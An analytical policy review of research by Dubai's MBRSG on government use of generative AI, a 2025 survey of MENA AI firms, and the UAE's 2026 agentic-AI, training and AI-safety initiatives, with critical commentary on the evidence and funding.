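Every Dubai government department has a Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for its use of AI. The researchers interviewed the officers at the electricity and water authority, the health authority, Dubai Customs, Dubai Police and the Human Resources Department, which was also a partner in the study. They chose these departments for their successful use of generative AI. The interviews are a good source on what leading departments do, but they cannot show which practices led to the success because there were no struggling departments for comparison.

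The officers advised departments choosing uses for AI to start from their goals and pick processes their staff already understood well. The most important step was to map how the work was done and find where AI could help, followed by checking that the department had usable digital data. They warned that a badly chosen project could do more harm than good, and that an older kind of AI was often a better fit than a generative model. Some departments scored their pilot projects to decide which to continue. The officers wanted these scores to cover quality, risk and employees' satisfaction as well as savings.

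They put subject experts, AI specialists and the people who run a process on the same team. In many cases employees could also propose uses. The officers said this built trust and exposed skill gaps. That is plausible, but the researchers did not interview the employees on those teams.

The departments had three tiers of training. IT specialists learned to build and maintain systems, units that used AI learned to apply it safely, and general staff were to learn about prompts and risks. Training for general staff was the least developed, and some departments had only plans for it.

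Not all five departments allowed free tools such as ChatGPT. The officers understood why a department might block them, but expected that employees would use them on their own phones anyway. They preferred to allow the tools and teach people to spot invented content and protect confidential information. They also wanted clear ways for staff to report errors, a named person responsible for fixing those errors, and a "human in the loop" who checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it.

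### The advice and its evidence

Shaer and colleagues' best-supported recommendation is shared training across departments. The survey found a large unmet demand for training, and the officers confirmed that programmes for general staff were missing. The authors want courses tailored to different jobs, with special attention to customer service, human resources, finance and administration, where they consider employees most vulnerable. Training would help these employees use AI, but the study does not show that it would protect their jobs.

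The authors also recommend ethics guidelines for the workplace, because most users in the survey knew of none. Dubai already had general AI principles, so they ask for practical rules that reflect how employees actually use the tools. They propose revising data privacy rules because a third of users had no firm objection to uploading other people's data. The case for human checks comes partly from the officers and partly from users' complaints about inaccurate output. The authors add that staff should declare where they used AI and how they verified the result.

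A skills taxonomy, a common list of AI skills with levels for each role, has less support. The authors take the idea mainly from the World Economic Forum. A better argument, which they don't make, is that respondents to their own survey rated their own skills, and some of the ratings were hard to believe. The authors do propose assessment tools to go with the list, which would give departments a more reliable measure than self-ratings.

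The advice to cooperate is based on the interviews. Competition between departments had driven much of Dubai's earlier progress, but the officers thought generative AI required too much money and expertise for each department to develop alone. The authors suggest joint purchasing and regular forums, mostly to benefit small departments, though none of the five departments they interviewed was small.

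Finally, they recommend that each department explain how roles will change and how fast. More than half of users had some concern about jobs, and the exposure estimate, though flawed, shows which staff most need an explanation.

### What the UAE has done since

Since the report, the UAE's federal government and Abu Dhabi have brought AI into central parts of their work. Any overlap with the report's proposals is not evidence that either government followed them, because Shaer and colleagues wrote their advice for Dubai, which has a separate administration, and many of the proposals are common.

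In 2025 the federal Cabinet approved the use of AI to help draft and review laws, through an Office of Regulatory Intelligence. Al Roumi (2026), the minister of state for government development, writes in *The UAE shows the difference between a government that uses AI* that the aim is to speed up legislation and simulate a law's social and economic effects before it passes, without replacing human judgment. In September 2026 the Cabinet also approved its own AI adviser. Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that the adviser's 32 AI assistants will analyse policies and laws, make recommendations and help ministers follow up on decisions.

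These uses are much harder than the ones the Chief AI Officers recommended starting with. A department can soon see whether AI has sorted customs forms correctly, but it may take years to learn whether a forecast of a law's effects was right, and even then other causes will be hard to rule out. Human judgment is a safeguard here only if ministers and their staff have the time and knowledge to question the analysis.

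The federal government is also moving fast. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that half of government sectors, services and processes would run on agentic AI within two years (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). Agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop for the project (ANI, 2026, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, with targets that include halving the time government operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%.

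The 50% goal is hard to reconcile with the officers' advice to choose uses one by one, because it sets the amount of AI before anyone has established where AI works. The accuracy target is also unclear. If it means 90% fewer errors, the government needs to know how many errors it makes now.

The strategy matches the advice much better on cooperation. It includes FedAI, a shared platform through which federal bodies can obtain AI models, exchange solutions and reduce costs. It also matches the advice on training, with a target of 80,000 federal employees. Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, describes courses at several levels, similar to the officers' tiers. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among the nine companies helping to provide the courses. These companies know the technology well, but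 because they also sell it, they are not the obvious choice to teach officials when not to use it.

Rashid (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* that Abu Dhabi plans to spend 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) by 2027 to become what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government. Its TAMM app brings together more than 1,000 services. Since October 2025, a feature called AutoGov has been able to renew licences and pay bills for residents who consent.

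Wesam Lootah, who heads Abu Dhabi's digital government, told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that more than 100 AI uses were live across over 40 government bodies, which share data systems and AI tools instead of each building its own. Shaer and colleagues wanted this cooperation, though Abu Dhabi did not rely on voluntary forums to get it. Rashid attributes the progress partly to money and to the authority to make bodies take part. Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*, calls Abu Dhabi's approach a model no democracy can copy.

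According to the interview, Abu Dhabi has trained 95% of its civil service in AI. This figure is not comparable with the 11% of users in Dubai's survey who had formal training, because it comes from the government that provided the training, while Dubai's comes from employees. A short online course might count as training in Abu Dhabi's figure but not in Dubai's.

Abu Dhabi's pilot with OpenAI is the closest match to the advice on human checks. In *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that the government converts its rules into a form that AI can read, and AI then helps officials check applications against them. The pilot began with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The Chief AI Officers in Dubai recommended this kind of narrow process with written rules. The officials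 may be the weak point, since front-line staff in Dubai's survey were among the most trusting of AI's output. If approving the AI's answer becomes routine, officials will sign off on decisions without really checking them.

Elsewhere in Abu Dhabi, the government already cannot check every case. TAMM handles more than 17 million transactions a year, and Lootah said 96% were completed autonomously. Many of these may be simple payments that need no judgment. For decisions that require judgment, the government would have to review samples or exceptions, and residents would need an easy way to challenge mistakes.

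Data rules are less settled. The pilot with OpenAI runs in data centres inside the UAE, and the federal strategy aims to keep at least 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. These measures reduce the risk of data leaking abroad but leave open what the government itself may do with the data. Rashid notes that Abu Dhabi's health facilities can share patients' records through a central exchange without written consent. It is unclear whether patients can refuse AI analysis of those records and still let doctors use them for treatment.

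Officials have mostly offered reassurance about jobs. Al Roumi calls the idea that AI will replace people a myth, and Al Naqbi (2026) argues in *We need AI to make government more human, not less* that it will free Abu Dhabi's employees for more complex work. But Abu Dhabi's government also plans to make AI agents part of its workforce and cut processing times from days to minutes, as Essaid (2026) reported in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*. Both could be true if there is enough complex work for those employees. Shaer and colleagues had asked for something more specific, an account of which roles will change and how quickly.

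Dubai has announced the training programme for 50,000 employees, and Al Roumi also points to the Dubai AI Seal, a certification scheme. The programme directly addresses the authors' main recommendation. The seal is less useful to an employee who wants to know whether she may paste a resident's file into a chatbot. The authors wanted workplace guidelines to settle questions like that.

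## The regional survey of 2025 and the proposals of 2026

After surveying Dubai's employees, Salem and his co-authors surveyed companies. *Bridging the AI Divide* (Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, October 2025) reports the answers of 327 AI and digital firms, described in the paper as small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), in ten countries of the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). Some were start-ups that build AI products, and others were firms in fields such as finance or education that had begun to use AI.

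These firms see governments from the outside, as regulators, funders and providers of infrastructure. Their answers can show whether a country's rules are clear to the people who have to follow them, but not whether its ministries have trained staff or usable data. All the survey percentages come from companies, though the authors also held policy roundtables and dozens of interviews, and they thank officials from Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Oman and Qatar for their contributions.

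### Who answered and who paid

About 68% of the firms surveyed were in the six GCC states, including 25.1% in the UAE and 16.8% in Saudi Arabia. Outside the Gulf, only Morocco (16.5%) had a large share. Egypt, the most populous Arab country, had 5.8%, or about 19 firms, fewer than Bahrain's 28. Tunisia had 1.5%, or five firms. Twelve Arab states, including Algeria, Iraq and Lebanon, were not in the survey.

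Alkhoudi and colleagues do not explain how they found the firms, how many they approached or when. Some of the work may predate 2025, since Alkhoudi presented findings from research on companies at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2024 (IGF transcript, *Data governance for children*, 2024). The sample also probably leans towards companies that had coped, because founders who gave up for lack of money or engineers were no longer running firms that could answer.

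Google.org paid for the study, as it had for an earlier one by the same three authors, *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*. Google's head of government affairs for the UAE praised the regional study in the launch announcement, MBRSG (2025). Salem and Alkhoudi also presented their research at an academy that Google ran for the region's regulators. In its blog post about the event, *Powering Responsible AI Policy Across MENA*, Google recommends Google Cloud to those regulators as a trusted partner.

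Google sells AI and cloud services, so it has an obvious interest in what Arab regulators hear about regulation. The authors state that the views are their own, and the report includes points a technology company would not welcome, such as a warning that a few big firms control most AI platforms and can influence the rules that others must obey. Google's funding is a better reason to be careful about what the study left out than about what it says. The study asked businesses about the costs of regulation but did not ask customers or workers how a lack of regulation harms them.

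### What the firms think of their governments

Of the firms surveyed, 45% rated the overall health of their country's AI ecosystem as good, 24% as excellent, 22% as average, and about 9% as poor or worse. The school's launch announcement cited the combined 69% who answered good or excellent as a sign of confidence in the region.

The 69% may mostly reflect confidence in the Gulf. It amounts to about 226 firms, and 223 of the firms surveyed were in GCC states, so the total would be much the same if nearly every Gulf firm were content and nearly every other firm were not. Alkhoudi and colleagues name the UAE and Saudi Arabia as the emerging leaders, which fits the government rankings of 2020, but their survey results combine all ten countries and so cannot confirm it. The survey chapter has only one passage about a single country, on enthusiasm for generative AI in the UAE. It appears in the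 middle of the discussion of regulation and looks like a leftover from the earlier report.

Firms were less positive about particular parts of the ecosystem. In the survey, fewer than a third rated their regulatory climate good or excellent, and only about a third rated the supply of AI talent positively. Funding received the most "poor" ratings.

Firms rated regulation overall much more highly than its specific aspects, which is odd. People often answer general questions more favourably than specific ones, but the authors may also have made a mistake. They report that about a third of firms chose "excellent" for digital infrastructure. If the third reported for regulation also refers to "excellent" alone, firms were far happier with their regulators than the text suggests. Elsewhere the authors write that most firms rated these aspects "average" or "good", and that a plurality "likely" see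 regulation as neutral or somewhat supportive, though "likely" is an odd word for them to use about their own data. The safest reading is that firms had mixed feelings about regulation and few thought it very restrictive.

To fund AI projects, 18.8% of firms had used government grants or subsidies, compared with 23.5% for venture capital or angel investors, 23.7% for corporate partnerships and 15.1% for personal loans. The authors do not say whether the other firms were refused grants, never applied or had none to apply for, and a government would need to know which before changing its grant schemes.

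The clearest message to governments comes from a question that asked firms to select, from a list, the three government actions that would help most. The report understates the result. If its percentages were shares of firms, they would add up to nearly 300%. The four it gives add up to 90%, so they must be shares of all the choices made. Multiplying each by three gives a rough estimate of the share of firms that wanted that action. The Dubai report also confuses shares of choices with shares of firms throughout.

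| Action wanted from government | Share of all choices | Approximate share of firms, if each chose three |
|---|---|---|
| More investment in AI research and development | 25.5% | 77% |
| Better access to AI education and training | 24.4% | 73% |
| Clear and supportive AI regulation | 22.3% | 67% |
| Financial incentives and tax breaks | 17.9% | 54% |

Alkhoudi and colleagues write that nearly a quarter of firms wanted governments to prioritise clear AI regulation, but the true figure is probably about two thirds. The 18.8% for government grants may also be too low, if firms could name more than one funding source.

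Firms saw both harms and benefits in regulation. The harms they cited most often were higher costs (22.6%) and slower innovation (21.2%), and the most common benefits were more secure and trustworthy AI (29.1%) and better access to certain markets (28.1%). Firms could choose several answers here too, so the order is more reliable than the percentages.

Only 31 firms were very familiar with their country's data policies, while 133, or 41%, were very familiar with its AI policies. One would expect the reverse in the Gulf, where data protection rules were binding and most AI policies were not. The authors suggest that governments had publicised their AI strategies more.

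Firms also complained about incompatible rules across the region, with 31.5% reporting trouble with them. The authors describe these as roughly a third of firms "operating across borders", but 31.5% is the share of all respondents. Firms that sell only at home have little reason to report such trouble, so the share is probably higher among firms that trade abroad.

Governments also need to improve their enforcement of intellectual property rights. Over 42% of firms said that someone had stolen or misused their intellectual property, nearly always inside their own country. Some obstacles have little to do with AI policy. The most common infrastructure complaint was the cost of electricity, followed by unreliable and expensive internet access.

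### Why firms have talent and countries lack it

About 88% of firms agreed that they had the skilled AI staff they needed, yet most were lukewarm about the supply of such staff in their country. Alkhoudi and colleagues offer two explanations. Gulf states have imported specialists with generous visas and high salaries, while scholarships and coding courses have improved the basic skills of existing staff. The question also asked about "necessary" talent, and a firm running one small trial may need only two or three specialists but could face a shortage once it tried something bigger.

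The second explanation is more convincing, because firms most often used generative AI only in particular projects (25.3%) or at a basic level (21%). Both answers may well be accurate, since a firm can get enough engineers by outbidding its rivals, without increasing the number in the country. The respondents included company leaders and heads of AI teams, who were in effect assessing their own hiring. Their wish for more government spending on training suggests that they did not expect the supply to last.

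Governments compete for the same people. A study led by Peter Zemsky at INSEAD, a business school, approached the question from the government's side. His team interviewed senior officials and AI leaders in the UAE and reviewed the approaches of Britain, Singapore, the United States, the EU and China. They concluded that government AI projects usually fail because data is scattered, too few people understand both policy and technology, and rules lag behind what governments already use. They rarely fail because the model performs badly.

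This agrees with much of the MBRSG research. Dubai's employees reported little training and little knowledge of guidelines, and Albous and colleagues found strategies in all six Gulf states but few binding laws. The three groups used different evidence (interviews, a staff survey and official documents), which makes their agreement more convincing. They are not fully independent, though, because Zemsky's interviewees included people from the Dubai Future Foundation and Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which promote government AI, and a co-author of the Gulf comparison works at MBRSG.

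### Following standards made elsewhere

Alkhoudi and colleagues argue that many Arab states have been "standard-takers rather than standard-makers". A few powers write the rules for AI with little input from the region, so Arab firms must meet rules designed for other markets. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by risk and requires assessments that a small company may lack the staff to carry out. When firms struggle to grow, their countries have less influence in the next round of negotiations, which makes it harder for them to shape later rules.

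One founder told the researchers that only entrepreneurs with a great deal of capital and the freedom to travel could compete with foreign companies, even in their home markets. This supports the authors' point about inequality more strongly than their point about standards, since capital and visas would matter whoever wrote the rules.

Their main evidence is that only Egypt and Saudi Arabia had formally adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But adopting those principles would mean accepting a standard written elsewhere, so a low rate of adoption fits their argument poorly. Egypt is not an OECD member, which suggests that other Arab states could also have adopted the principles and chose not to. The survey did not test the argument either, because its questions on regulation covered only firms' own countries and the region. It did not ask how often firms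 had changed a product to satisfy EU or US regulators.

A stronger version of the argument is about technology more than treaties. Pericas (2026), in a policy brief for the College of Europe, writes that investment by American and Chinese companies is locking parts of the Arab world into those companies' infrastructure and standards. A ministry that builds its services on a foreign company's cloud and models accepts that company's technical choices, whatever treaties its government has signed. Pericas wants the EU to respond by offering its expertise in regulation. That might help Arab governments bargain by giving them another source of rules, but they still wouldn't be writing their own.

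### What the authors recommend

The report's recommendations follow the firms' complaints fairly closely. Alkhoudi and colleagues want governments to fund research and training, simplify compliance, clarify rules and bring national rules closer together. They suggest shared computing facilities for firms that cannot afford their own hardware. They also want companies to have a say in AI policy, but this should be balanced with input from citizens and civil society, who have even less influence over Gulf AI policy than businesses do.

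Under the 2026 proposals, Arab countries would not all follow the same plan. This is sensible given how different the countries are, but the 2025 survey has too little data from outside the Gulf to show what a plan for Egypt or Tunisia should contain.

The findings on firms' own safeguards are the most useful to a government that buys AI. About 73% of firms had at least partly introduced risk assessments, and about 77% had at least partly introduced data governance (controls on the quality and handling of data). Third-party evaluation was rarer. Only about a quarter of firms had fully introduced it, and 11.6% had not begun. Nearly 15% kept no formal records of their AI systems' decisions and data, so if a system wrongly refused someone a permit, the firm might be unable to explain why.

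The firms described their own conduct and had reason to present it favourably. A firm that answered "partly" could also have had only a single document. Limited budgets, a shortage of ethics expertise and uncertainty about future rules held many firms back. The authors therefore propose financial incentives, clearer guidance and affordable outside audits. Governments could also require record-keeping and audits in their contracts, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to introduce them.

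Alkhoudi and colleagues also cite a warning from Meredith Whittaker of the messaging app Signal that AI agents create new openings for surveillance and attack, because they need access to a person's browser, messages, calendar and payment details to carry out tasks. They add that agents could undermine national policy and public trust unless governments set safeguards early. Six months later, the UAE announced that it would run half of government on agentic AI.

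### The roadmap and the safety institute

MBRSG has since published a set of regional proposals, *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region* (February 2026). An earlier policy brief from the school, *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), argued for a national AI safety institute in the UAE. The school's catalogue names no author for either, so they are best treated as the school's positions. Salem may still have contributed to them, because the catalogue's entry for *Bridging the AI Divide* also leaves him out, listing only Alkhoudi.

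The roadmap is meant to help Arab states learn to work within AI rules as the rules develop, and gain more influence over future ones. It proposes clearer regulation, mechanisms for responsible AI, alignment across borders, and support for infrastructure, talent, research, capital and intellectual property. Nearly every item matches a complaint in the survey of firms, which is good evidence that companies want these measures. It is much less certain that the measures would give Arab states more influence abroad.

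Aligning rules across borders is probably the hardest part, because states must agree on rules that most of them have not yet written for themselves, and somebody has to lead. In the earlier study of UAE firms, MBRSG recommended a UAE-led model of regional cooperation. Saudi Arabia, which also wants to lead the world in AI, might not accept that. Funding is another difficulty, because the Gulf states can pay for data centres and research far more easily than Jordan or Tunisia can.

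The safety institute would research AI security, work on verification methods and coordinate with other countries. The school published the brief in July 2025 in response to that year's agreements between the UAE and the United States, which it values at $150 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. The UAE gained access to advanced chips and promised to keep American technology from being diverted. The school argues that a country hosting so much computing power needs the expertise to secure it. It believes the UAE is well placed to do this because of its record in cybersecurity, its good relations with competing AI powers and its state investment through companies such as G42.

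The first advantage is relevant, but the other two are less straightforward. The more firmly the UAE commits to protecting American technology, the harder it may be for China to regard it as a neutral partner. State investment pays for an institute but makes its work more delicate, since the institute might have to report that a system built by G42, the national security adviser's company, was unsafe. The proposal would be stronger with guarantees that the institute could publish unwelcome results.

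The brief is also mainly about security, meaning the protection of infrastructure and investments. A resident who receives a wrong decision from a government system has a different safety problem. Alkhoudi and colleagues noticed the same change of emphasis elsewhere, such as when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

In May 2026 the UAE launched a National AI Test and Validation Lab, which does part of what the school had proposed. According to MEA Tech Watch's *UAE Establishes National AI Test and Validation Lab to Strengthen Deployment Readiness* (2026), organisations can use the lab to check an AI system's accuracy, safety and compliance before deploying it widely. The lab would address the resident's problem more directly than the proposed institute would, provided that government bodies have to use it and act on the results.

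### The plans of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the school opened registration for an online course in Arabic on managing AI and digital transformation in government. It developed the course with Oxford's Saïd Business School and UNESCO. UNESCO pays, so accepted participants study for free, and those who finish receive a digital certificate. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد للإدارة" تطلق برنامجاً لتأهيل 25 مليون موظف عربي* (2026) reports a target of 25 million government employees in 22 Arab countries.

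The course exists, but the figure of 25 million is an ambition. It is almost 200 times the combined targets of Dubai's programme for 50,000 employees and the federal programme for 80,000. The announcement included no deadline or number of places. The number of people who have finished the course in each country would be a better early measure, particularly in the poorer states, where governments have less money for their own training.

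Free training in Arabic removes the barriers of cost and language, and MBRSG has included case studies written for Arab public employees. The content covers data governance, law, cybersecurity, ethics and leading change, which suits managers and specialists. But the biggest gap in Dubai was in basic training for general staff, such as clerks, who may find that a course on leading digital transformation has little to do with their jobs.

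The school announced two further projects on 25 November. The more original is the AI Atlas, a map of how government bodies and companies use AI. Al Bayan describes an interactive dashboard where decision-makers could look up projects by organisation, sector and stage, with assessments of their ethics and effects. The Dubai Future Foundation's research programme supports the project, and Stanford researchers and several public and private bodies in Dubai are taking part. So far the school has presented a prototype.

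A complete atlas would show which government AI systems are running in the region. Most information now comes from strategies, opinion surveys and official announcements, which do not show this reliably. If departments describe their own projects, the atlas will probably contain many successes and few abandoned pilots. If only officials can see it, it will help departments learn from one another but leave residents no better informed. Police and security systems will be the hardest to include and are among those the public most needs to know about.

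The other project is a set of courses to certify assessors of AI ethics, run with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. The school has announced the courses but not the number of places. They address the shortage of expertise that firms reported, and more assessors could make outside audits cheaper. But few firms will pay for an audit that no law or contract requires.

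Salem also mentioned research programmes with Google, Microsoft and Meta, and a project to monitor AI safety around the world. Microsoft and Google are also helping to train federal employees to use AI agents, so two of the school's partners in research on AI adoption stand to gain from that adoption.
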